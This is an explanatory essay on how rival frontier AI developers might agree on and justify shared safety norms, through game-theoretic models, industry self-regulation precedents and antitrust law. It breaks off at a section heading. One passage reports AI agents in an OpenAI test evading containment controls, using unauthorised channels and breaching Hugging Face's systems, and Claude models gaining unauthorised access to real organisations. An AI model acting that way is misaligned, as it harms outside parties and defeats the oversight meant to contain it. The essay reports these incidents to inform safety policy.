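# Industry-wide safety norms among competing AI developers: how they can be agreed and justified

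## What an industry-wide safety norm is

An industry-wide safety norm is a safety rule that the companies in an industry expect one another to follow, and hold one another to, whether or not a law requires it. The industry here is frontier AI, and the frontier developers are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. These companies compete for customers, staff and capital. Following a safety rule takes time or money that a rival can save by ignoring it, so it is not obvious how competitors could come to share such a rule, or why a company should consider itself bound by it if they did.

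One simple rule would be that no developer releases a new frontier model until someone outside the company has evaluated it. Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed something close to this on 14 July 2026. According to Infobae's *Los cuatro jefes de la IA ya coinciden en frenar* (2026), he wants the United States to create a standards body funded by the industry and overseen by the federal government. Developers would give it their frontier models up to 30 days before launch, and it would test them for cybersecurity and biological risks, weaknesses in their safeguards and signs of deception. Taking part would be voluntary at first and later a condition of selling the model in the United States. The rule's wording might hardly change between the two stages, but a company that broke it would only disappoint its peers while it was voluntary, and would break the law once it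 was mandatory.

### The same rule in five forms

A rule that a single developer writes into its own handbook is a policy. One example is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which requires the company to add safeguards as its models reach certain thresholds of capability and risk, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. A company can adopt a policy without anyone else's consent, and the policy can be stricter than anything rivals would agree on. But it doesn't bind other companies, and the company that wrote it can change it. The political philosopher Rob Reich said in an interview, Stanford HAI's *Rob Reich* (2022), that companies' codes do not amount to much unless they become industry-wide practices, because the bad practice continues elsewhere.

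Under a norm, people expect certain behaviour of one another and penalise those who don't comply. Reich's example was gene editing. Jennifer Doudna, one of the inventors of the CRISPR technique, helped to convene her fellow biomedical researchers, who adopted a moratorium on using it on human eggs, sperm and embryos. The moratorium did not stop one researcher from doing so a few years later, but scientific meetings then withdrew their invitations, journals refused his papers, and the Chinese government eventually imprisoned him. In 2022, Reich asked whether anyone could name an AI scientist who had lost their place in the field because of a model they built, and he thought that almost nobody could. What happens to the first person or company to break a norm is still a good test of whether it exists. The analogy with biology is imperfect, because a biologist needs journals and conferences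 to have a career, whereas a frontier developer needs rather little from its rivals. Any sanction on a developer would therefore have to come mostly from staff, customers, investors or the public.

The rule as stated also doesn't say whether a week of testing by a hired consultant counts as outside evaluation, or how much of the model the evaluator must see. A technical standard specifies the tests, the level of access and the tester's qualifications, so that two companies that both claim to have complied mean the same thing. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, report the view of Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution that developers must keep investing in "scientifically valid" ways of testing their models, and that regulation will carry less weight without them. But even a perfect standard does not by itself oblige developers to use it.

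A contract is binding, but only on those who sign it. A developer could put the rule in a contract with an evaluator, promising to release nothing until the evaluator has reported. According to *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, an opinion piece in The American Conservative that is critical of Anthropic, the company already has a large contract with an evaluator, worth $1 billion over five years to the consultancy Accenture. Rivals are not parties to such an agreement and would have no claim if the two sides relaxed it. Developers could instead contract with one another, which would give each a claim against the others, to the extent that competition law allows the agreement. A company founded next year would owe nothing under either contract. A norm can apply to that company because an expectation does not require a signature, but no court would enforce it.

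A law applies even to newcomers and unwilling developers. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, prefers regulation for this reason, in a passage quoted by The American Conservative. But a law does not apply beyond the border, and it may require less than a norm would. According to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, several recent American state laws require companies to publish descriptions of their safety practices, and the company no longer thinks this is sufficient. A developer could meet a requirement only to disclose by honestly describing tests that it runs entirely in-house, so a norm of outside evaluation would demand more than the law. A norm can also become law. According to *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), banking supervision began by agreement among the supervised institutions, and statute made it binding only later.

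### The break-in and the essay

In July 2026 AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) escaped from a test at OpenAI and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI was testing the agents' cybersecurity skills under controls that should have kept them off the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got round these controls, communicated through unauthorised channels, and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure as well as Hugging Face's systems. No human directed the individual steps. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that engineers had seen some unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its significance until an audit in July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) likewise describes several warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.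 OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, for an independent analysis, but only of the days from 7 to 13 July, as Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes. Anthropic then searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of its own evaluations and found three incidents, later four, in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations. The model that mainly drove the July break-in was an internal research model that OpenAI had not released, so a rule requiring outside evaluation only before release would not have covered it.

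Two months later, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must slow the rate at which they improve their models so that safety work can keep up. He reasoned that AI had begun to speed up the building of the next generation of AI, and that a more capable swarm of agents, no better aligned than the one in July, could cause catastrophic damage. He proposed three steps. First, each frontier company would give a team of outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access to verify its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic immediately committed to this. Second, companies in democratic countries would coordinate on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law prevents this. Third, democratic and authoritarian governments would coordinate as far as possible. Replies came within two days. Sam Altman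 of OpenAI promised to match the first step and, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*, saw no need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption. Musk wrote "Dario is right" and, according to Outlook India, later added that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public. Hassabis called the direction correct, said that the details needed work, and pointed to his own plan for a standards body. All four had now endorsed a slower pace but, as Infobae observed, no two of them had proposed the same thing.

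### Why one company's restraint does not settle the matter

Amodei could commit Anthropic to the first step by himself, but he could not do the same with the second. If a developer finishes a model and waits 30 days while outside evaluators test it, a competitor may release a similarly capable model in the second week without any evaluation. The misuse the first company hoped to prevent is then possible with the competitor's product, and the first company has lost a month. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe how each company, able to slow only itself, moves faster than any of them thinks wise. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier developers signed a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which also describes every company and country as under intense pressure not to slow down on its own. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools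 for a deliberate slowdown.

Restraint by one company still prevents the accidents that company would have caused, such as the break-in at Hugging Face. It may also spread. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, a follow-up essay from that November, Amodei (2026) writes that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He calls this the "Race to the Top". His evidence is his own experience of hiring, without figures, and he concedes a tension in the strategy, which works best for the company in the lead even though being in the lead also accelerates the field. Imitation can still start a norm, and a practice has become a norm once the imitators would object if somebody stopped. OpenAI paused training on its most capable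 model, GPT-6 Astra, for a little more than two weeks, according to The Indian Express, but the pause did not oblige any rival to do the same.

### Procedural, structural and substantive norms

Amodei's steps range from access for evaluators to limits on progress. The norms developers might share vary in the same way, so it helps to sort them into three kinds.

A procedural norm governs how developers make decisions, including whom they hear, what they disclose and which review comes first. One example is the rule requiring outside evaluation before release. Rosenbacke and colleagues recommend another, which is to record before any consequential decision who supplied the evidence, who challenged it and which named person decided. Neither norm dictates the decision itself. A company could submit its model for evaluation, read an alarming report and still release the model without breaking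 the first rule.

The rule presupposes outside evaluators with enough access to find anything. Requiring them is a structural norm, which means that certain institutions must exist and have certain powers. Amodei's embedded evaluators are one example, and the Standards Authority for Frontier AI that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up is another. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that it is modelled on FINRA, the self-regulatory body for American brokers. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three companies hope to launch it without government oversight by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Whether its rules become industry-wide norms depends on whether other developers accept them. Huamani and Chan report that Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, responded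 to Amodei's essay by complaining that a handful of powerful labs in one country would be agreeing on the standards.

Substantive norms concern what developers may build or release, at what risk and with what safeguards. Microsoft AI's draft code for its own models, published on 14 September 2026, includes the constraint that a model must never resist correction or shutdown. This is currently one company's policy, but rivals could adopt it as a norm. Another example is the "speed limit" Amodei would like on models that can develop improved versions of themselves. Both restrict the outcome, no matter how careful the procedure that led to it.

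Some rules are harder to place, such as "pause if a model crosses a danger threshold". Much of this rule is procedural: when to measure, who reads the result, and how soon the pause begins. In this it resembles the rule by which stock exchanges halt trading when prices pass a level fixed in advance. Somebody must also have the power to order the pause, which is a matter of structure. But developers could agree on all the procedure and still disagree about the threshold. One could set it at a model that can find unknown flaws in common software, and another at a model that can break into a defended network without human help. They would then act differently on the same test result. The word "pause" is also ambiguous. Musk had in mind holding back releases, whereas OpenAI had stopped training, and in July a halt to releases would have left the internal model running.

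Developers could settle who decides the threshold by leaving it to an institution, but this would not reduce the norm to procedure, because the institution's members would still need grounds for their decision. Hassabis's standards body would have something like this role, since it could coordinate a slowdown among the labs if that seemed necessary.

So the division applies to the parts of a rule, and a single rule may have parts of all three kinds. Even then the division is not perfectly clean, because procedures also need evidence. Whether 30 days is too short for an evaluator to find anything, for example, is a question of fact. But companies can sensibly agree on 30 days before they know the answer and change the figure when they learn more, whereas agreeing that a model is safe does not make it safe.

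### The claim to be tested

This contrast between what agreement can and cannot do suggests a claim about where shared safety norms get their authority. The claim draws on business ethics, chiefly on integrative social contracts theory, which Thomas Donaldson and Thomas Dunfee developed in the 1990s. On their theory a norm binds the members of a business community when they have consented to it and it violates no hypernorm, a norm basic enough to judge those of any community. Donaldson and Dunfee were writing about business in general. Applied to frontier developers, the claim has three parts:

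1. Developers can establish procedural and structural norms by contract, that is, by an agreement that they are free to refuse.
2. Substantive safety norms must rest on evidence about what models can do, how much harm could follow and how well safeguards work. The developers' consent cannot stand in for that evidence.
3. Norms of all three kinds bind presumptively. A developer must follow them unless it can show sufficient reason for departing from them.

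To illustrate the third part, suppose a developer learns that criminals are exploiting a flaw in a model already on the market. Only the successor model fixes the flaw, and it is still awaiting outside evaluation. Waiting thirty more days would leave users exposed. That may well be a sufficient reason to release early, and a developer who gives it still accepts the norm. If the developer's only reason is that a rival has released early, it is much less clear whether this could ever be sufficient. Yet this is the reason competing developers will have most often.

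## How competing developers can reach an agreement and keep it

Suppose two developers, A and B, are each about to finish a new model. Each can be careful, which means testing the model thoroughly and fixing what the tests find, or it can rush the model to market. If both are careful, each gets a payoff of 3. If both rush, neither gains on the other and both have more accidents, so each gets 1. If only one rushes, it wins most of the customers and gets 5, while its careful rival gets 0. The payoffs stand for everything a company cares about, including its reputation and avoiding harm. A's payoff comes first in each cell.

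| | B is careful | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A rushes** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Rushing is better for A whatever B does, which makes it A's dominant strategy. If B is careful, A gets 5 by rushing and 3 by being careful. If B rushes, A gets 1 by rushing and 0 by being careful. B is in the same position, so both rush and get 1 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if both were careful. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and exchanging promises does not resolve it, because even if A believes B's promise to be careful, A still gets more by rushing.

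### Repeated play and the delay before detection

However, developers release models repeatedly, so a rival that loses out in one round can respond in the next. Suppose A and B are each careful as long as the other has been careful, but rush in every round after the other first rushes. Later payoffs count for less. The discount factor, δ, is the value today of a payoff of 1 in the next round, so a patient company has a δ close to 1.

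If A is always careful, it gets 3 in every round, which is worth 3/(1 − δ) today. If A cheats, it gets 5 now and 1 in every later round, which is worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Being careful is at least as good when

3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ, that is, when δ ≥ 0.5.

So two companies can keep an agreement to take care, with no court to enforce it, if each values the next round at least half as much as the present one. The threat to rush if the other company does is credible, because once each expects the other to rush, rushing is its own best choice.

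Now suppose that B needs two rounds to find out. A collects 5 twice before the punishment starts, and the condition becomes

3 ≥ 5(1 − δ²) + δ², that is, δ² ≥ 0.5, or δ ≥ 0.71 approximately.

With six rounds of undetected cheating, the threshold is about 0.89. In general, a payoff that arrives when the cheating is discovered must be worth at least half as much to the cheat as the same payoff today. A company can't easily make itself or its investors more patient, but it can let others find out sooner what it is doing. Amodei's embedded evaluators would help even if they had no power to stop anything, as long as they shortened the time that cheating goes undetected. Without them, that time could be long. Even OpenAI was slow to understand the warning signs before the July break-in, and a rival would have seen less.

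The calculation assumes that everyone can tell whether a company is being careful or rushing. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) points out that care comes in degrees, and that when an agreement is unclear, the other side has no clear violation to respond to. A company may also neglect safety without intending to. Under the rule that A and B follow, one misread incident would end cooperation permanently. Askell and colleagues therefore see value in some forgiveness, which keeps a mistake from starting a cycle of distrust. But a company that expects to be forgiven has less to fear from cheating.

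The possibility that one developer wins outright does more damage. Suppose A and B have a discount factor of 0.9, but each round has a 50% chance of being the last. A payoff in the next round is then worth only 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 times as much as the same payoff today. This is below the threshold, so care breaks down even though both companies are quite patient. A larger prize has a similar effect. If the lone rusher got 20 instead of 5, the threshold would rise from 0.5 to about 0.89, even with detection after a single round. A developer that had already won would also have no reason to fear that its rival might start rushing.

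Askell and colleagues think that very rapid progress would make AI development more like a single-round game than a repeated one. They also consider a race with no end, in which companies compete only to stay ahead. A repeated game describes that kind of race much better. Much of the disagreement over whether developers can police themselves is about which kind of race they are in.

### When each would be careful if the other were

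The incentives change if a lone rusher gets 2 instead of 5, perhaps because courts would hold it liable for accidents or because its own managers fear a catastrophe. If B is careful, A now does better to be careful too, getting 3 rather than the 2 it would get by rushing. If B rushes, A still does better to rush, getting 1 rather than 0. Mutual care and mutual rushing are both stable, and neither company gains by exploiting the other's care. Game theorists call this an assurance problem, because each company only needs to be sure enough that the other will be careful.

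If A thinks B will be careful with probability p, A's expected payoff is 3p from being careful and 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p, from rushing. Being careful is therefore at least as good for A as rushing when p is at least 0.5. The threshold is higher if being careful while B rushes would hurt A more. If A would get −4 rather than 0 in that case, for example because it might go out of business, p must be at least 5/6. Two companies that both want mutual care can therefore still end up rushing because each doubts that the other will be careful.

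Some statements by the developers' leaders fit this version better than the prisoner's dilemma. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes an exchange at Davos in January 2026. Asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too, Hassabis answered "I think so." Amodei said that he would also prefer that, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. Neither answer committed the speaker to anything, and a developer in a prisoner's dilemma would also like everyone to agree to a pause, since it prefers a payoff of 3 to a payoff of 1. Its behavior would differ between the two games only once it was certain that its rivals had stopped and had to decide whether to stay stopped itself.

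Verification helps in both situations, but for different reasons. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, it limits how much a developer can gain by cheating before the others respond. In the assurance problem, nobody wants to cheat, but each side doubts that the others will take care, and verification can reassure them. A developer then has a reason to admit inspectors even if its rivals have not yet done so, because proving that it is taking care makes them more likely to do the same. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, the rival would only learn from the inspections that it could safely rush.

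Fudenberg and Koh show that the speed of verification matters too. In their model, two firms keep improving a technology, and each improvement risks a disaster that would wipe out both. A firm can stop but not restart, and the danger ends only when both have stopped. Once the risk is high enough relative to the profit from further progress, each firm wants to stop if and only if the other does. If each sees immediately when the other stops, they never race beyond a certain point, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will see this and stop as well. If each learns of the other's stopping only after a long delay, racing until disaster strikes becomes an equilibrium, because a firm that stopped would lose ground to its rival and remain in danger until the rival found out and stopped too. If the delay is short enough, and the payoffs meet some further conditions, the firms always stop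 eventually, but they go past the point where they would have stopped with no delay by an amount roughly proportional to the delay.

The case for faster verification weakens once firms suspect that a rival might never stop. If firms learn quickly whether a rival has stopped, each loses less by stopping first, since a reasonable rival will soon follow. But each also loses less by racing until the rival has demonstrably stopped, and if both wait for that, neither stops. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's numerical examples, each firm gives the other only about an 8% chance of being willing ever to stop. Time is scaled so that racing brings disaster after one unit on average. When news takes more than about 2.3 units to arrive, the firms can still stop together on an agreed date. When it takes between about 0.6 and 2.3 units, they always race to disaster. Below 0.6, stopping first becomes worthwhile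 and cooperation returns. The exact figures depend on invented payoffs, but the practical lesson seems sound. If trust is low, a modest improvement in monitoring could do harm, and developers would do well to agree on a common stopping date rather than each wait for the others.

### What changes the payoffs

A company that rushes alone might get a payoff of 5 or 2, depending on the rest of the economy. Askell and colleagues, then at OpenAI, examined what determines this payoff. They assumed that companies care only about profit, which they did not believe but considered a useful worst case. They also assumed that being first brings at least a moderate advantage, though they acknowledged research in which late entrants often do better. Companies in most industries invest in safety because unsafe products lose customers, lead to lawsuits and break regulations. According to Askell and colleagues,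 this is why drug companies, which also gain by being early, do not race to the bottom. They expected each of these pressures to be weaker in AI. Customers cannot judge how safe a complex model is, even its developer may not know, and much of the harm would fall on people who never bought it. There was also little regulation aimed at AI when they wrote.

Their condition for cooperating generalises the calculation above. Let *a* be a company's payoff when both are careful, *b* when it alone is careful, *c* when it alone rushes and *d* when both rush. It is rational for the company to be careful if

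p*a* + (1 − p)*b* > p*c* + (1 − p)*d*.

A developer therefore has more reason to be careful when it trusts the other side more (a higher *p*), gains more from mutual care (a higher *a*), loses less by being careful alone (a higher *b*), gains less by rushing alone (a lower *c*), and loses more if everyone rushes (a lower *d*). Liability lowers *c* and *d*. Customers who pay more for safe products raise *a* and *b*. To change these quantities, Askell and colleagues recommended that companies correct false beliefs about how far their interests conflict, do some safety research together, open more of their work to oversight, and reward adherence to safety standards.

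The five factors do not always matter equally, and trust can backfire. With the original payoffs, A gains 1 by rushing if B rushes too, but 2 if B is careful, so the more A trusts B to be careful, the more it is tempted to rush. Askell and colleagues make an exception for games in which each side prefers to do the opposite of the other, and a single round of this prisoner's dilemma is another exception. Meetings and assurances among chief executives are therefore most useful once something else, such as liability or a credible threat of retaliation, has made rushing alone unprofitable.

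### Promises that a developer is free to refuse

Developers and regulators cannot always know how dangerous a developer's technology is. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) model this difficulty in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*. Pairs of developers race for a large prize over about 100 rounds. A developer that takes safety precautions pays a small cost each round and advances at a speed of 1. One that skips them avoids the cost and, in the main examples, advances at a speed of 1.5, but it may suffer a disaster and lose all its winnings.

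The best choice for the developers collectively depends on the probability of that disaster. At a speed of 1.5, skipping precautions raises their combined payoff if the probability is below one third, because the faster pace more than makes up for the risk. Above about 78%, self-interest is enough to make developers take precautions. Only the range in between needs a norm, because developers would do better collectively by taking precautions, but those who skip precautions do better individually and others copy them. However, nobody may know in advance which range a new technology is in, and a rule that punishes every risk-taker would suppress useful innovation in the lowest range.

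Han and colleagues propose letting developers choose whether to commit to precautions. Two developers may make this commitment before the race, and it takes effect only if both agree. Those who refuse may take risks without penalty. Those who commit and then cheat are punished by being slowed down, either by the other party, which also loses some speed by doing so, or by an outside institution. The researchers simulated a population of 100 players who tended to copy whichever strategies were earning the most. Some players committed and cheated, some refused openly, and some took precautions without committing. Others honoured their commitments, and of these, some punished partners who cheated while the rest left the punishing to others.

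When the risk was low, most players came to openly refuse to commit, which was the best outcome for the group. In the lower part of the middle range, players who honoured commitments and punished cheats did best. At higher risks, most players took precautions without a commitment. Results were similar with an outside institution. Without the option to commit, effective punishment that did little harm to the punisher suppressed risk-taking even when the risk was low, while weak punishment left too much risk-taking in the middle range. When players could commit, weak punishment also allowed some to prosper by committing and then cheating.

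This gives some support to the idea that developers can create norms through an agreement they are free to refuse. Refusal did not spread through the middle range because the players who punished cheaters also skipped precautions whenever the other side would not commit, so a refuser could not benefit from their restraint. A developer that promises to be careful whatever its rivals do would give up this protection.

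Two assumptions limit how far the result applies to frontier AI. First, the model assumes that a disaster wipes out the risk-taker's own winnings and harms nobody else. When Han and colleagues call risk-taking collectively beneficial, they mean beneficial to the developers. Counting the public's losses as well would shrink the range in which skipping precautions is best, possibly to nothing. Second, the model assumes that someone can slow down a developer that cheats. Han and colleagues suggest that legal contracts could do this, but competition law may restrict what rivals can do to one another.

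### Whether more rivals make the race more dangerous

Each example so far involves two developers, but the frontier has several. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model any number of firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system that matches or exceeds human ability across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the chance that its AGI causes a catastrophe. They assume that being first is enormously valuable and that a catastrophe would harm every firm, whichever one caused it.

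If the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes into speed, and AGI arrives sooner and with a higher risk of catastrophe. Beyond a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though AGI has a negative expected value for them. In an article by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), Dziuda explained that a firm that dropped out would still suffer the catastrophe, so it may as well stay in and hope to win. This would explain why some companies warn about AI while spending billions on it. As Bueno de Mesquita noted in the same article, it also gives them a selfish reason to want industry-wide rules, which relieve the pressure to match a rival's pace.

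More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but whether they also make it safer depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical number. Below it, firms can put some of the extra resources into safety, so restricting computing power could backfire.

A year earlier, one of the three, Polborn, had reached nearly the opposite conclusion about the number of developers in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn 2025). In that paper's model, each player chooses how tightly to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology more competitive, but a catastrophe strikes everyone if the least restricted technology crosses an unknown threshold. A single developer is still safest, but two are more dangerous than any larger number when the prize is small compared with the catastrophe. The benefit a player gets from loosening its restrictions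 slightly is proportional to (N − 1)/N², where N is the number of players. This is 0.25 for two players and 0.16 for five, because a small advantage over one rival is less likely to decide the contest when there are several others.

The two models' conclusions differ because they describe different choices. In the 2026 model, a firm diverts resources from safety to gain speed, and dividing the industry strengthens its motive to do so. In the 2025 model, restrictions don't directly reduce a player's payoff, and the risk depends only on the least cautious player. Neither model has been estimated from data on AI companies, so neither is enough to support an argument that developers should merge or that more should enter the market.

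The two models' disagreement over unilateral restraint matters more for a shared norm. In the 2026 model, according to the Harris School of Public Policy, a firm that credibly commits to going slowly should cause its competitors to slow down too, and all of them can benefit. This is close to Amodei's hope for a "Race to the Top". In Polborn's model, one firm's restraint does nothing for safety as long as another is less cautious, and it lowers the restrained firm's chance of winning. A cautious equilibrium can exist only if the player who most wants to win has no reason to break it. If loosening restrictions has a large enough effect on who wins, all players drop all restrictions, even those who value victory very little. An agreement among the most safety-minded developers would then achieve little unless the most reckless one joined.

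### Whether industries keep their agreements

Evidence from other industries can help to choose between these possibilities. A firm that pollutes or has an accident damages the reputation of its whole industry, so the firms in an industry have some common interest in restraint. According to Nash, who compared the environmental codes of American trade associations, such codes have appeared only in industries that the public and government consider unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking in self-control. One of these was the chemical industry, whose American trade association started a programme called Responsible Care in 1989 in response to the public's low opinion of the industry (Lenox 2004, *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*). By the late 1990s the association's members made about 90% of the country's basic chemicals, so low coverage was not the programme's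 main problem.

Lenox lists three ways such a programme can fail. The worst firms may join to hide behind the good name of the others (adverse selection), members may slacken after joining (moral hazard), and firms may enjoy the industry's better reputation without contributing to it (free riding). In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox used Responsible Care to test two predictions. Supporters of self-regulation expected membership to make good practice normal, because firms would feel pressure to resemble their peers. Critics expected firms to take the credit without doing the work. The results favoured the critics, and King and Lenox concluded that opportunism can overcome even strong pressure to conform and that effective self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit sanctions.

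Lenox told Duke University's student newspaper that pollution had fallen across the industry, mainly because of public pressure and greater efficiency (Duke Chronicle, *Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). Both affect members and non-members alike, so the fall does not show that the programme worked. The industry replied that it had since replaced the old codes with a new management system and added a mandatory security programme with third-party verification. King and Lenox's findings therefore apply to the original version, and the added outside checks are a step towards what their conclusion recommended.

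The usual example of success is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which American nuclear operators founded in 1979 after the accident at Three Mile Island. It inspects its members' plants and helps them share good practice. Askell and colleagues report that INPO has a better reputation than Responsible Care, and suggest that this may be due to its agreement with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a government agency that can monitor the programme and impose meaningful sanctions. However, INPO's reputation doesn't measure how many accidents it prevented. Nuclear operators also had less reason to cheat than AI developers do. Most served their own territories, so an operator that cut corners could save money but could hardly take its neighbour's customers. In the terms of the example, the payoff from rushing alone was closer to 2 than to 5. The standards body that Google, OpenAI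 and Anthropic plan to launch would have no government oversight, and its members would have more to gain from cheating.

At the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, leading AI companies pledged to develop safety frameworks, documents setting out how a company will evaluate and manage severe risks. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) counts adherence to these pledges among its 37 indicators. By its July 2026 edition, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published frameworks and updated them, but the institute could find no full framework from Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek or Mistral. The published frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who could decide to stop. A company can therefore produce the document it promised in Seoul without restricting itself very much.

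The Index tries to assess what companies do as well as what their documents say. Seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas, using public evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026 and a survey that five of the companies answered. One area covers the quality of the safety frameworks, and another covers the tests companies have run on their current models. Anthropic had the highest overall grade, a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. No company got better than a D+ for its preparations against extreme risks from future systems. Of the eight companies also graded in the previous edition, in winter 2025, four had lower overall grades this time and only Meta had a higher one.

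These grades are informed opinions rather than measurements of compliance. The experts could weigh the indicators as they saw fit. The institute, which campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, acknowledges that it has to assume companies' official reports are true, so a high grade depends partly on what the company says about itself. It also cannot always tell a company with poor safety practices from one that discloses little, so a low grade for a secretive company is weak evidence about its conduct. Embedded evaluators could supply some of the missing information if they were allowed to publish their findings.

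The clearest evidence comes from promises that companies have openly changed. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approach certain danger levels. Some now make a pause conditional on what their competitors do. One of the Index's reviewers complained of a "moving goalpost". The complaint is fair, since others had relied on the promises, but the payoffs make the change unsurprising. A developer that pauses alone gets the 0 in both the assurance problem and the prisoner's dilemma. The players who did well in Han and colleagues' middle range also made their restraint conditional.

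A conditional promise can still support an agreement if the other developers can tell when the condition is met. The developers' current promises don't make that possible. The institute notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each said they support slowing or pausing in some circumstances, but only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including China, stop at the same time on identical and verifiable terms. None has said what would trigger such a pause, what would end it or who would judge.

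## What competition law allows rivals to agree

According to Lawfare, US antitrust (competition) law might prohibit developers from jointly setting the terms of such a pause, because this would look like a detailed agreement among direct competitors about when to sell their products. Developers may therefore be unable to create by contract some of the norms they most need.

### The Sherman Act

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains trade a little, so the Supreme Court reads the section as prohibiting only unreasonable restraints. Some agreements between competitors are illegal per se, which means a court condemns them without asking what effect they had or why the parties made them. Agreements to fix prices, divide customers or restrict output usually belong to this group. Courts judge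 most other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits.

Two bakeries that agree to bake fewer loaves break the law even if nobody can show that the price of bread rose. But if they build a shared oven and agree on a schedule for using it, a court would ask whether the oven's benefits to customers outweighed the harm from the schedule.

Both standards require an agreement. As Felstead (2025) explains in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, a developer that pauses on its own initiative is unlikely to violate Section 1, and courts have refused to treat rivals' tacit imitation of one another as a conspiracy. Leading by example, as in Amodei's "Race to the Top", is therefore the legally safest way to start a norm. But even an informal understanding between competitors can count as an agreement, and the Department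 of Justice, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), state attorneys general and private parties can all sue over it.

### Why safety was no defence for the engineers

The National Society of Professional Engineers had an ethical rule that forbade its members to compete for work on price. When the government sued, the society argued that price competition would lead to deceptively low bids and tempt engineers to do inferior work, which would endanger the public. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court refused to consider whether this was true, because Congress had already chosen competition and a group of competitors could not reopen the question for its own market. In the main passage, quoted in O'Keefe (2021), *Antitrust-compliant AI industry self-regulation*, the Court said that the policy of the statute rules out any inquiry into "whether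 competition is good or bad" and that an exception for potentially dangerous goods and services would be "tantamount to a repeal of the statute".

O'Keefe notes that the engineers' argument closely resembles the argument against racing in AI. Developers, too, say that competition tempts them to do inferior work that puts the public at risk. They may have much better evidence than the engineers had, and the possible harm is far greater, but the Court did not reject the engineers' defence for lack of evidence.

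The Court did leave some room for ethical rules that help a market work. In *California Dental Association v. FTC* (1999), it considered a code that restricted dentists' advertisements of low prices. Patients can hardly judge dental work or dentists' claims about it, so a rule against misleading advertisements might improve competition. The Court therefore required a full analysis under the rule of reason. Unlike the engineers, who had argued that competition itself was dangerous, the dentists could argue that their rule helped customers choose.

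A safety norm among AI developers would need an argument like the dentists'. Customers cannot easily tell a safe model from an unsafe one, so a norm that screens out unsafe models could help them. However, according to O'Keefe, only benefits to customers count, not a lower risk to the public at large. A company whose AI agent deletes its files is a customer, but most victims of a pathogen designed with a model's help would not be. A court may therefore have to disregard the strongest moral reason for a norm.

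### Sharing information about threats

If a developer discovers that criminals have found a way round its safeguards and warns its rivals, a court would see almost no restraint on competition, because each company can still build, price and release whatever it likes. The warning is also easy to justify, since every company's customers get a safer product. The Department of Justice and the FTC took this view of sharing cybersecurity information in a 2014 policy statement, which Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* suggests as a model for AI. The statement covered technical information such as the signatures of attacks and the defences against them. Incident reports and newly discovered weaknesses in models are similar. Felstead reports that the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, already have a voluntary arrangement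 for sharing information, though few details are public.

The legal risk comes from what else the companies might tell one another. Sharing prices, costs, customers and release dates can help rivals stop competing. Yet to know whether its rivals are slowing down, a developer needs similar information, such as how much computing power they are using and when their next training run begins. Detecting broken commitments quickly makes cooperation more stable, but rivals take a legal risk if they do this by exchanging plans directly. An independent evaluator could instead examine the plans and report only whether each company had kept its commitments.

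### A common evaluation method

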